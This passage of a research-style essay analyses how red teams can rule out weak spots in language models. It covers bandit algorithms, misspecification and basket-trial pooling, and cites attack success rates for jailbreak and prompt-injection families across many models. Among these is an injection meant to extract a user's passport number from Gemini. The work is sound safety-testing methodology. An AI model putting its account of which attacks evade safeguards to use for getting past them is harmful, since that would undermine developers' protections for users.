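Well-defended models matter most here because a red team might hope to clear them. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average attack success rate in Fang and colleagues' tests, and 15 of the 30 attacks never succeeded on it. But one obfuscation attack, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, succeeded 82% of the time, and an attack that wraps the request in a story or report succeeded 51% of the time. A red team that picked five of the 30 attacks at random and measured their success rates perfectly would have had a 69% chance of missing both. With ten attacks, the chance would have been 44%.

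GPT-5.1 shows the same pattern with a higher average success rate. Six attacks never succeeded on it, and another succeeded 94% of the time. That attack also succeeded every time on Qwen3-14B but never on GPT-OSS-120B. A red team that chose it as a reference family because of its record on other models would have seen only failures on GPT-OSS-120B and cleared the model, even though another attack succeeded on it 82% of the time.

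The Rasch model is wrong in the same way about whole categories of attack. On GPT-5.1, attacks that present the request as code or another formal structure succeeded 65.2% of the time on average, and obfuscation attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, the formal attacks succeeded only 2.1% of the time. If the offset between the two categories were the same on both models, obfuscation attacks would succeed about 0.4% of the time on GPT-OSS-120B, far below the 5% threshold. Their true average was at least 7.5%, because one of the 11 obfuscation attacks succeeded 82% of the time.

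Knowing the strongest family in advance would avoid these problems, but the strongest family also changes from model to model. Fang and colleagues also sorted the attacks by how they search for a working prompt. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the model's replies had a success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, the adaptive attacks had a success rate of only 26.8%, compared with 50.9% for the other group.

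More recent models from a single developer differ in the same way. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges agree, and finds that the strongest attack varies by model. One-shot persuasion succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. On Fable 5.1, its success rate came within a percentage point of that of a tree search, which uses far more resources to explore many versions of a prompt. With a 5% threshold, the measured rates make persuasion a weak spot only on Fable 5.1. A ceiling based on Fable 5 would have been too low by a factor of up to 18.

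Despite these counterexamples, some pairs of attacks have a ceiling by construction. If one attack tries everything another does and more, it must succeed on every request where the simpler one would have. Testing the more thorough attack can then rule out the simpler one as a weak spot on any model. But this works for nested versions of the same attack, which a red team would normally put in one family anyway. Role-play and encoding aren't nested, so evidence for a ceiling between them has to come from data, and so far the data contain too many exceptions.

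## What if the correlations are unknown or wrong?

A relation between attack families can have exceptions and still save probes, as long as the red team knows how large the exceptions can be. Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne (2021), in *Dealing With Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification*, worked out how the number of probes depends on their size. They start from a linear bandit and add a deviation for every arm:

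average payoff = weighted sum of the arm's features + the arm's own deviation.

Each deviation lies between −ε and ε, and the tester has to choose ε in advance. *Misspecification* is the gap between the assumed relation and the true one. The problem is an ordinary linear bandit when ε is zero, but when ε is very large, the features give almost no information and the arms might as well be unrelated.

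### The price of allowing for exceptions

Réda and colleagues study how to find the m arms with the highest averages. A larger ε allows more sets of averages that fit the relation but would change the correct answer, so the minimum number of pulls can rise but not fall. They prove that it reaches the minimum for unrelated arms at the latest when ε exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest averages.

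The proof requires only that an alternative have a different correct answer and that the algorithm get that answer right too. It therefore also applies to an all-clear, where the alternatives are models with at least one family at 5% or more.

Suppose all 20 families have a true success rate of 1%, and the red team knows only that no two families' rates differ by more than a certain amount. The hardest alternative to rule out has one family at 5% and the other 19 as close to 1% as that limit allows. At an error of 5%, the minimum for an all-clear is then:

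| Largest possible difference between two families | Hardest alternative | Minimum number of probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | all 20 at 5% | 107 |
| 1 point | one at 5%, 19 at 4% | 156 |
| 2 points | one at 5%, 19 at 3% | 265 |
| 3 points | one at 5%, 19 at 2% | 631 |
| 4 points or more | one at 5%, 19 at 1% | 2,140 |

Once attack success rates can differ by four percentage points, the relation between them no longer reduces the number of tests needed. Real attacks can differ by much more. In Fang and colleagues' tests of GPT-OSS-120B, success rates ranged from 0% to 82%.

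Réda and colleagues show that no algorithm can discover the size of the exceptions as it goes and need few probes when the relation holds well, if its error guarantee has to hold whatever the exceptions are. The minimum number of probes depends on all the models that the algorithm must judge correctly. If the red team can't name a limit on the exceptions, these include a model with 19 families at 1% and one at 5%, and only probes of that one family can reveal the difference. The minimum is therefore 2,140 probes even if the tested model follows the relation perfectly.

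Checking the relation on a few families first doesn't solve the problem. If one of 20 families is an exception, checking five at random will miss it 75% of the time, even if the check itself is perfect. Checking all 20 would find it, but would require the testing that the red team was trying to avoid.

Algorithms designed to maximize total payoff can adapt to an unknown ε, but Réda and colleagues explain that this adds an extra loss on every pull, proportional to ε. A red team that is only looking for weak spots can accept a similar loss.

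### An algorithm that allows for exceptions

Réda and colleagues' own algorithm, MISLID, takes ε as an input:

1. Pull a few arms whose features together determine all the weights.
2. Find the set of averages that is closest to the results so far and fits the relation to within ε.
3. Find the alternative that is hardest to tell apart from this estimate. It must also fit the relation to within ε, but have different top arms.
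4. If the results rule out even this alternative, stop.
5. Otherwise, choose the next arm at random, favoring arms that help to distinguish the two, and return to step 2.

Réda and colleagues compared MISLID with LinGapE, which assumes the relation is exact, at a permitted error of 5%. Two tests used simulated data with ten arms, and the algorithms had to find the top three. In the second, the researchers added 5 to the average of the fourth-best arm, which moved it into the top three. The other tests used data on ten epilepsy drugs and on one listener's taste in 103 music artists.

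| Test | Largest deviation | Gap between the last top arm and the next | Average samples, LinGapE | Average samples, MISLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, exact relation | 0 | 0.28 | 577 | 890 |
| Simulated, one exception | 5 | 0.28 before the change | 553 (wrong 96% of the time) | 5,156 |
| Epilepsy drugs | 0.02 | 0.062 | 21,593 | 42,751 |
| Music artists | 0.206 | 0.022 | 10,907 (wrong more than 5% of the time) | 289,703 |

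LinGapE stopped about as early with the exception as without it, so a tester could not tell from the length of the test that the answer was wrong. With a more cautious stopping rule, LinGapE was wrong every time. In the drug data, where the deviations were smaller than the gap, both algorithms needed about a tenth as many samples as one that ignored the features.

Choosing ε too cautiously also requires more samples. In another simulation, the true largest deviation was 1, and Réda and colleagues ran MISLID with ε set to 0.5, 1 and 2. The number of samples rose with ε, and at 1 and 2 it was close to the number for unrelated arms.

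The estimate of ε for the drug and music data is the largest error of a linear model fitted to the complete dataset. A red team can't calculate this for a new AI model, because it would already need to know every family's success rate.

### A rule for families without probes

A red team can rule out a family that it hasn't probed only if

predicted rate + largest allowed deviation < threshold,

where the predicted rate already includes a margin for sampling error. If the sum is 5% or more, the family could be a weak spot without making any of the results less likely.

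The result in the Rasch example holds only if such deviations are small. The ceiling for a family 3 units weaker than the strong one was 3.0%, but it rises to about 7.7% if the offset is wrong by 1 unit. The red team can tolerate an error of at most 0.54 units, which would make the weaker family's odds of success 1.7 times as high as expected.

More probes of the strong family reduce the sampling error but not the error in the offset. Even if the red team knew that the strong family's rate was exactly 30%, its estimate for a weaker family would still depend on the offset. A family 2 units weaker, for example, would have a rate of 5.5%.

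Offsets can be wrong by far more than 1 unit. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the offset between formal and obfuscation attacks differed by at least 3 units from GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-120B. To allow for a 3-unit error, the red team could rule out a family only if it expected that family to be about 5.5 units weaker than the strong one, with a predicted success rate below 0.2%.

### What it costs to learn a ceiling

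The red team could measure the correlations instead of assuming them, and more easily than an advertiser could. Gupta and colleagues point out that pulling several arms at once would reveal their correlations, but the standard bandit problem doesn't allow it. An advertiser needs a special survey to do this, and seeing the first version of an ad may change a person's response to the second. A red team can try all 20 families on the same request, starting a new conversation for each probe so that one attempt doesn't affect the next.

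The plan that clears 20 families with 97 probes relies on the other families each succeeding on at most 2% of the requests where the reference family fails. By the zero-success rule, confirming this for one family takes 149 requests on which both that family and the reference family fail, since a family with a 2% success rate would fail all 149 with probability 0.98^149, or just under 5%. A pilot study that confirms it for 20 families takes 149 × 20 = 2,980 probes.

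The ceiling then saves 1,180 − 97 = 1,083 probes on each later model. Two models save 2,166 probes and three save 3,249, so the pilot pays for itself only from the third model that shares the ceiling. (If the pilot model needed an all-clear anyway, the pilot also provides that, and the red team comes out ahead from the second later model.)

The two stages don't need a correction for multiple testing. If a weak family makes a later all-clear false, either that family's ceiling was wrong or the reference family's success rate was too high. Each of these errors has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. But a wrong ceiling that passes the pilot by luck can cause false all-clears on every later model.

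Looser ceilings are more likely to be correct and cheaper to confirm, but they require more probes of the reference family on each later model:

| Ceiling | Pilot probes | Probes per later model | Pays for itself from | Total for the pilot and ten later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,980 | 73 | 6th model | 6,710 |
| 2% | 2,980 | 97 | 3rd model | 3,950 |
| 3% | 1,980 | 144 | 2nd model | 3,420 |
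| 4% | 1,480 | 287 | 2nd model | 4,350 |
| 4.5% | 1,320 | 571 | 3rd model | 7,030 |
| None | 0 | 1,180 | – | 11,800 |

For ten later models, a 3% ceiling is the cheapest, although it works only if the reference family's success rate is below 2.06%.

These totals assume that the other families never succeed where the reference family fails. If each of the 19 succeeded on 0.1% of those requests, independently of the others, the chance of confirming all the 2% ceilings without any successes would be 6%. Allowing one success per family, both in the pilot and in later tests, increases the pilot to 4,720 probes. Testing the 20 families separately would also take more probes, so the saving per model rises to 1,706 probes, and the pilot still saves more probes than it uses by the third model.

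The totals also assume that the later models share the ceiling. A pilot on one model can't show this, no matter how many requests it includes, because it samples only one model. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of models exceed the ceiling, the red team would need to run pilots on 59 randomly chosen models and find no exceptions. That would take about 176,000 probes, and the next round of safety training could still change the relation.

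### Using a prior instead of a limit

The red team could also use a probability distribution to describe how wrong the relation might be. Hong and colleagues compare this with a fixed limit in latent bandits, where the table of average rewards for each hidden state may contain errors. One version of their algorithm takes a known limit ε on these errors and subtracts it from the table's predictions before deciding whether the results contradict a state, so it is less likely to drop the true state. The bound on the lost reward then grows by 2ε with every pull. Another version starts with a prior distribution over possible tables and updates it as results come in.

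The simulations used ten arms and five states, with average payoffs between 0 and 1, and added random errors to the table. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, algorithms that used the table without allowing for errors did much better than ordinary algorithms, which had no table. At 0.2, their advantage shrank, and in the worst tenth of runs they did worse than the ordinary algorithms. The version with a prior beat the ordinary algorithms even in those runs. The version with a fixed limit did no better than the one that didn't allow for errors.

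An all-clear that relies on a prior has a weaker guarantee. The chance of a false all-clear can be low on average across the models the prior describes, but much higher for an unusual type of model.

A realistic prior also raises the ceilings. If the red team in the Rasch example thinks the weaker family's offset is about 3 units, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the ceiling rises from 3.0% to about 10%. The ceiling stays below 5% only if the standard deviation is at most about 0.5 units, and the red team would need tests of many other models to justify a value that small.

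### Pooling: evidence from cancer trials

Some statistical methods use the test results to estimate how similar the groups are. Cancer researchers have studied these methods for *basket trials*, which give the same drug to patients who have the same mutation but different types of cancer. Each type of cancer is a "basket". Baskets often have few patients, so researchers would like to use the results from one as evidence about the others.

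In red-teaming, each basket corresponds to an attack family, each patient corresponds to a probe, and a patient who responds to the drug corresponds to a probe that the model refuses. A false positive, which means concluding that the drug works in a basket where it doesn't, corresponds to ruling out an attack family that is a weak spot.

The simplest method is to pool all the results and estimate a single rate. *Basket trials in oncology*, a review of trial methods, reports that researchers sometimes do this and that it can increase false positives. Suppose a red team runs three probes from each of 20 families. If all 60 fail, it can conclude that the average success rate is below 5%. But if one family succeeds 20% of the time and the others never do, there is a 51% chance that all 60 probes fail.

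Pooling is also risky when the groups differ in size. *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to sequential monitoring for futility* mentions a trial with 4 to 26 patients per basket and warns that the largest baskets dominate a pooled estimate. An adaptive red team could have the same problem, because it probes some families more than others.

A *hierarchical model* is more flexible. It assumes that the log-odds of the baskets' response rates come from one normal distribution, whose variance it estimates from the trial. The model pulls the baskets' estimates strongly toward a common average if the estimated variance is small, and treats the baskets almost separately if it is large.

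Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, simulated such trials and found that the results contained too little information to show whether pooling was appropriate. They concluded that simple pooling may still be useful when there is strong reason to expect all the groups to respond similarly.

Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, confirmed the problem and proposed a partial solution. They simulated four baskets with up to 30 patients each. A 20% response rate meant the drug didn't work, and the target rate was 35%. They set every method to have a 10% false positive rate when the drug worked in no basket.

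| True response rates | What the column entries measure | Separate tests | Hierarchical model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% in all four baskets | Chance of detecting that the drug works in a basket | about 72% | about 97% | about 81% |
| 20% in one basket, 45% in three | False positives in the first basket | 10.4% | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| 20% in one basket, 30% in three | False positives in the fourth basket, where the rate is 20% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 20.3% |

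The hierarchical model works very well when the baskets are alike, but if one of the four differs, false positives rise from about 10% to 55.3%. Chu and Yuan explain that the model has to estimate the variance between baskets from only four observations, one per basket, even if each basket has many patients. In their simulations, the model pooled strongly whether or not the baskets were alike.

Their calibrated model replaces the estimated variance with a formula based on how much the observed response rates differ. They tune this formula on simulated trials so that the model pools strongly when all baskets respond at the target rate and hardly at all when some don't respond. The model works less well when response rates fall between the values used for tuning, as in the last row of the table.

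A red team with 20 families has more groups, but success rates near zero make it harder to spot a family that differs from the rest. After 20 probes per family, a family with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of producing no successes. If the other families also produce none, all 20 look identical, and a model that pools families by observed similarity will pool them most strongly.

More cautious methods avoid most of the errors but also lose most of the benefit. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) simulated five baskets with 13 patients each. When the drug worked in only some baskets, the hierarchical model gave up to 42.1% false positives, compared with a target of 10%. The most cautious method, which pools a basket only if its observed response rate is identical to another basket's, kept false positives at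 or below 11.2%. But when the drug worked in every basket, this method detected the effect 89.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for separate tests.

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, give a general reason for this trade-off. When a trial in children borrows from an earlier trial in adults, for example, the adult results are already fixed, so they can only change how many children must respond before the researchers conclude that the drug works. In the paper's example with 40 children, 13 responses are enough to conclude that the response rate is above 20%, with a false positive rate of 4.3%. If good results in adults lowered the requirement to 12, the false positive rate would rise to almost 9%. The paper proves that when a most powerful test exists for the new data alone, as it does here, no method of borrowing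 can increase power without allowing more false positives.

The same argument applies to a red team that has already tested role-play and wants to use the results to rule out encoding with fewer probes. If it accepts 40 failed probes in a row instead of 59, encoding will pass 12.9% of the time even if its true success rate is 5%. The role-play results can justify the smaller number only if the red team assumes a relation between the two families that makes such a success rate unlikely.

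Some researchers accept more errors in exchange for smaller trials. In *Bayesian methods*, the planners of a sepsis trial acknowledge that using earlier data will raise the false-positive rate above 5%. A red team can make the same choice without assuming any correlation between attack families. If it accepts a 10% chance of a false all-clear, it needs only 45 failed probes in a row per family, or 900 probes for all 20 families instead of 1,180.

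## What happens to the correlations after safety training?

Even a correctly measured ceiling applies only to the version of the model that the red team tested. Developers use red-team results to train the next version, and this training can change the correlations between attack families.

Suppose reference family A succeeds on 20% of requests. Family B succeeds on 32% of those requests and on 2% of the rest, or 8% overall. The developers then train the model until A never succeeds, and the training has no effect on B. For 1,000 requests, the numbers are:

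| | Requests where A succeeds | Requests where A fails | B's successes where A succeeds | B's successes where A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 800 | 64 (32%) | 16 (2%) |
| After training | 0 | 1,000 | – | 80 (8%) |

The 2% ceiling was correct before training, but it should now be 8%. A red team that still uses the old ceiling will run 97 probes of A, see them all fail, and clear every family, although B is a weak spot. This false all-clear is certain, and even if A still succeeded on 0.1% of requests, it would happen 91% of the time. Running 59 probes of B itself would miss the weak spot only 0.7% of the time.

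The ceiling no longer holds because training changed which requests A fails on. Before training, A failed mostly on requests that B also failed on, but now it fails on easier ones too. A larger pilot study before training would only have made the red team more confident in the 2%.

The all-clear would be true if training against A also protected the model against B. B's success rate on the 200 easier requests would have to fall from 32% to below 17% for B to stop being a weak spot, and to 2% for the old ceiling to remain correct.

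The Rasch model has the same problem. If training lowers A's success rate from 20% to 1%, a fixed offset implies that B's rate falls from 8% to 0.35%. B's actual rate could still be 8%.

### Reference families are likely training targets

The strongest attack is usually the best reference, and developers also have the most reason to train against it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google used automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 to create training data for Gemini 2.5. The attacks were prompt injections, which in the tests below were meant to make the model reveal a user's passport number. Two of the three attack methods produce ordinary language, and the third adds strings of random tokens. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

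| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

In the calendar tests on Gemini 2.0, the three methods had almost the same success rate, so any of them might have seemed a good predictor of the others. On Gemini 2.5, a red team that relied on the random-token method to predict the others would have seen no successes and cleared the model, even though tree search succeeded 94.6% of the time.

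Google had used all three methods to produce the training data, so training on an attack family doesn't ensure that it weakens as much as the others. Training may not explain the whole difference, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, and the paper suggests that this helped the attacks in ordinary language keep working.

The same researchers replayed 1,799 attack prompts that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had run only this test. Old prompts can fail while the attack family still works, so a red team that retests a family after an update has to develop new attacks against the new version.

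### Does protection extend to other families?

Safety training often protects a model against attacks that weren't in the training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defense that learns to rescale some of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the defended model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on plain requests and two families of jailbreaks. The average was 98.3% after training on human-written jailbreaks alone and 97.2% after training on optimized strings of characters alone.

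The choice of training attacks would hardly matter if all defenses worked like this. But a defense with an average rejection rate of 96.4% can still have a weak spot.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, report results for separate attacks. They trained three open-weight models against an attacker model that kept learning during the training. They then tested the models with five automated attacks that the training hadn't included. The table shows success rates for two of the models:

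| Type of attack | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings | 44.7% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 31.9% | 12.5% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Tree search over rewrites | 49.7% | 25.6% | 45.9% | 10.0% |
| Evolving templates | 42.2% | 16.3% | 34.7% | 7.2% |
| Growing library of strategies | 79.1% | 22.8% | 59.7% | 22.8% |

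Every attack became less successful after safety training, but the relations between their success rates changed. On Qwen2.5-14B, optimized strings worked better than repeated rewriting before training and worse afterwards. A red team that assumed the old offset between the two still held would have predicted a 4.5% success rate for rewriting, just below the threshold, when the real rate was 12.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of optimized strings fell to 2.2%, while the strategy library still succeeded 22.8% of the time.

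The training protected even less against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, because Yu and colleagues trained only on single prompts. On the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, training cut the success rate of adversarial single prompts in one benchmark from 36.5% to zero. The multi-turn attack, which could try ten strategies on each request, succeeded on 94.9% of requests before training and 79.1% afterward.

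An attacker that adapts during training seems to help. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a 17.33% larger improvement in safety from an evolving attacker than from a fixed one. But in Yu and colleagues' comparison, the multi-turn attack still succeeded on 89.9% of requests against a model trained with that method.

The best-controlled evidence on which attack families training helps defend against comes from a much simpler kind of model. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) studied Laya, which reads a text and chooses one of several listed answers instead of writing a reply. Khan and P fine-tuned one copy on examples of four attack families and a control copy on the same number of extra examples without attacks. Newly worded attacks that insert a sentence succeeded on 33% of items in the control and 3% in the attack-trained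 copy. New attacks that alter characters or add irrelevant text succeeded on 25% and 20%, respectively.

Khan and P conclude that protection carries over between attacks with the same surface form, in this case a sentence that names one of the answers. Training can also make attacks from an unseen family more successful. When they trained a copy of Laya only on altered characters, the damage from a new kind of irrelevant text rose from 17.0% to 23.2%. The control rules out the extra examples themselves as the cause. Laya is not a chat model, so these effects may be larger or smaller in chat models.

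*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar limit in language models that reason before they answer. Safety training on plain harmful requests reduced the success of three attacks that were not in the training data, but it was less effective against a large, varied collection of jailbreaks.

The largest of these efforts is at OpenAI. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained a model to find prompt injections and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1, which had no training of this kind, to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues kept some material out of training, including the strongest attacks, some sets of tasks and all agentic coding. On this material, GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% and reached 89% in the best case.

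That is substantial generalization, but 89% resistance means attacks still succeed 11% of the time, more than twice the 5% threshold. The imitated-reasoning attack succeeds 4.1% of the time, which is below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty and grading errors can keep any model's measured resistance below 100%. The held-out material also tests new situations and stronger attacks more than new attack families.

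A family's average success rate can be below the threshold while most requests remain vulnerable to at least one of its attacks. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), safety training lowered the average success rate of human-written jailbreaks on Qwen3-8B from 1.4% to 0.7%. At least one jailbreak still worked on 61.6% of the harmful requests, down from 90.6%. With a 5% threshold, this family would pass both before and after training.

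A red team can rely on a ceiling set before safety training only if the training weakens the other attack families about as much as the reference family. In most of these experiments it didn't, although it usually made unseen attacks less successful.

### An outdated ranking of attacks

Old results can also mislead a red team that is only looking for weak spots. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* measured how much. For each harmful request, the tester could try up to five attacks from a library of 30 and stopped at the first success. The paper compares four ways of choosing the order:

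1. Sort the attacks by their success rates in an earlier test on 50 other requests.
2. Have a language model rank the attacks for each request, using those rates and descriptions of the attacks and the tested model.
3. Use Thompson sampling, starting from the historical rates and updating them after each request. A historical rate has the weight of five trials, so new results soon outweigh it.
4. Start from the language model's ranking and adjust it using the results so far. The adjustment is gentle: 20 failures and no successes cost an attack about three places.

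With historical rates, the choice of method hardly mattered. All four methods found a successful attack within five attempts for 99% of requests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 87% to 90% on Gemma-4-26B and 77% to 80% on GPT-5.2. Without historical rates, the first method amounts to a random order, and its success rates fell to 83%, 74% and 19%. Thompson sampling recovered much of this loss by learning from the outcomes of its attempts, reaching 96%, 80% and 64%.

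The researchers then added three defenses to GPT-5.2, one at a time. The first tries to reconstruct what the user really wants, the second checks whether the model responds consistently to altered copies of the prompt, and the third is a filter that detects harmful content. The table shows the share of requests for which each method found a success within five attempts:

| Method | No added defense | No added defense or historical rates | Reconstructed intent | Altered copies | Filter |
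|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical order | 77.0% | 19.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
| Language model ranking | 79.0% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 64.0% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| Ranking with feedback | 79.8% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 34.6% |

The filter lowered the historical order's result from 77% to 19%, both by blocking many attacks, which reordering can't fix, and by changing which attacks work best. The attack that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best. Ranking with feedback reached 34.6% against the same filter, so at least 15.6 of the 58 lost percentage points were due to a bad order.

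Using feedback also takes many tokens and makes the results depend on the order of the requests. The language model read about 12,000 tokens per request to rank the attacks, several times as many as the attacks themselves used on GPT-5.2 without added defenses, although about 90% of the 12,000 came from a cache. Over five different request orders, success within five attempts varied by up to eight percentage points for Thompson sampling and up to two for ranking with feedback.

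These defenses were added around a model, not through safety training, and the aim was to find one successful attack, not to show that none exists. When an attack family that used to work well keeps failing, testers looking for a weak spot switch to other families and so correct the mistake of relying on it. But in a plan that uses that family as a reference, the same failures count as evidence that the other attacks don't work either.

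### Bandits that allow for change

Some bandit algorithms are designed for arms whose payoffs change over time. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits*, extend the latent bandit, with its table of payoffs for each hidden state, to a state that can switch at random between pulls. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a probability for each state.
2. Draw a state according to these probabilities, and pull the arm that the table gives as the best for that state.
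3. Update the probabilities using the result.
4. Adjust them for the chance that the state has switched since, and start over.

Suppose role-play attacks succeed 3% of the time against a robust model and 30% of the time against a fragile one, and a red team is 99% sure that a model is robust. If an update has a 10% chance of switching the model from one type to the other, the red team should be only 89% sure afterwards. If eight role-play attacks then fail, the team can be 99% sure again.

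Eight probes would be a very small retest, but the calculation assumes that an update can only switch the model between types already in the table. Training that blocks role-play attacks but leaves encoding attacks with a 20% success rate creates a new type. The role-play probes then fail, which wrongly makes the red team more confident that the model is robust.

In simulations with five arms and five states, the algorithm collected far more payoff than algorithms that start again whenever they detect a change. Hong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the payoff lost over n pulls, which grows roughly like n^(2/3) × √(number of states × number of periods without a change) and doesn't depend on the number of arms. This limit applies to payoff, so it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm can rule out a weak spot.

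Hou, Tan and Zhong (2024), in *Almost Minimax Optimal Best Arm Identification in Piecewise Stationary Linear Bandits*, give a fixed-confidence guarantee. Their algorithm looks for changes by comparing recent results with slightly older ones. After a change, it checks whether the new conditions match any earlier ones, so it can reuse the old data. It then finds an arm whose average payoff over all the conditions is close to the best.

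That average is the wrong thing for a red team to estimate. If encoding never succeeded on the first nine versions of a model but succeeds 20% of the time on the tenth, the average is 2%, even though the version people are using now has a weak spot. Detecting changes is also less useful here than in finance, one of the paper's examples, because a red team normally knows when the developers have updated the model but doesn't know which families the update affected.

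Both papers also assume that the tester's choices don't influence the changes, but in red teaming they do, because developers train against the attacks that the red team reports as successful. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (2025) comes closer to red teaming, because each choice affects the hidden state as well as the current payoff. But the state changes according to a fixed linear rule, which developers are unlikely to follow when they decide what to fix after reading a report. The goal is also still to collect payoff.

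### What can a red team do after an update?

One option is to retest a random sample of families directly. Each family takes 59 probes, so testing five of the 20 takes 295. This works well if the update has broken many of the assumed relations. If five families no longer fit, a random sample of nine includes at least one of them 97% of the time. If only one no longer fits, the red team must test 19 families for a 95% chance of including it, which saves only 59 probes.

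Random retests are more useful as an alarm over many updates. If a single exception persists and the red team tests a fresh random sample of five families each time, it misses the exception in all ten of ten retests only 5.6% of the time. On average, though, it finds the exception at the fourth retest, after three false all-clears. These figures assume that each test of a family is perfect. The red team should draw the sample after training, so that developers can't prepare the model for the chosen families.

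A safer rule is to discard all the old pairings (results that compare families on the same requests) after every update. This keeps the red team from relying on an outdated ceiling, but it also stops the team from saving tests, because a pilot for 2% ceilings saves as many tests as it uses only if those ceilings last for at least three later versions.

Direct test results can also become outdated. Yu and colleagues describe *adversarial forgetting*, in which training against new attacks makes a model vulnerable again to old ones. Their method counters this by mixing old attacks into the training. It chooses them by Thompson sampling and multiplies all earlier counts of successes and failures by 0.9 in each round, so older results count for less.

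This is a sensible way to choose which attacks to repeat, but using it to rule out weak spots would be risky. After one update, 59 failed probes would count as 53, so six new failed probes would bring the total back to 59. But if the update had raised the attack family's success rate to 20%, all six new probes would still fail 26% of the time, and testers would miss the weak spot.

The third remedy is to keep the reference families out of training. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train against published test prompts, which improves scores without making models more robust. *AgentRedBench* (2026) therefore keeps its test scenarios secret and changes the selection with each version. Developers who submit a model receive the success rate of each type of attack, but never the attacks. They can still use those rates to choose which types to train against, so secrecy protects a reference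 family only if developers also agree to leave the whole family out of training.

If family A's success rate falls without anyone training against it, the training must have had some wider effect, but that effect may not reach family B. When Khan and P trained Laya only on direct instructions, the success rate of untrained sentence attacks was 4.3%, compared with 34.3% in the control. Attacks with unusual Unicode characters succeeded 34.7% of the time in the control and 32.5% after the training. The sentence attacks count as successful only if the model chooses the attacker's answer, while the Unicode attacks only have to make it stop giving the right one. A red team that used the sentence attacks as its reference would have seen a large improvement that hardly applied to the Unicode attacks, even though it had kept the reference out of training.

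If the reference attack A is withheld from safety training, its success rate may also stay too high for it to be useful. The plan with 97 probes works only if that rate is below 3.06%, and a strong attack is less likely to fall that low if nobody trains against it. Developers would have to leave the model more exposed to one of the strongest known attacks to reduce the number of probes needed later.

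## How many probes have adaptive methods saved in practice?

Most of the savings described so far come from calculations and simulations. Researchers have also run adaptive methods on real language models and compared them with random or equal sampling. But they usually wanted to find successful attacks, pick the best of several models or estimate an average score. A method can do any of these while skipping tests that would be needed to rule out weak spots.

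### Finding attacks with separate arms

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, treat ten attack styles, such as role-play, slang and historical scenarios, as the arms of a bandit. A safety classifier judges each reply, and the result changes only the estimate for the style that produced it, so the arms share no information. They tried two rules for choosing the next style:

- *ε-greedy* picks the style with the highest success rate so far 90% of the time and a random style otherwise.
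- *UCB* picks the style with the highest value of (success rate so far) + √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of attempts and n is the number with that style.

The second term in UCB is a bonus for styles with few attempts, and it shrinks slowly. After 1,000 total attempts, a style tried 100 times still has a bonus of 37 percentage points.

Ziakas and colleagues allowed either one or ten attempts on each of 104 harmful requests. The table compares the better of the two rules with Atoxia, an attack model that doesn't adapt to its target during the test:

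| Target model | Atoxia, one attempt | Red-Bandit, one attempt | Atoxia, ten attempts | Red-Bandit, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.1% | 70.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82.7% | 71.2% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.3% | 39.4% | 41.4% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.4% | 35.6% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6% | 31.2% | 88.3% | 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 36.6% | 82.4% | 93.3% |

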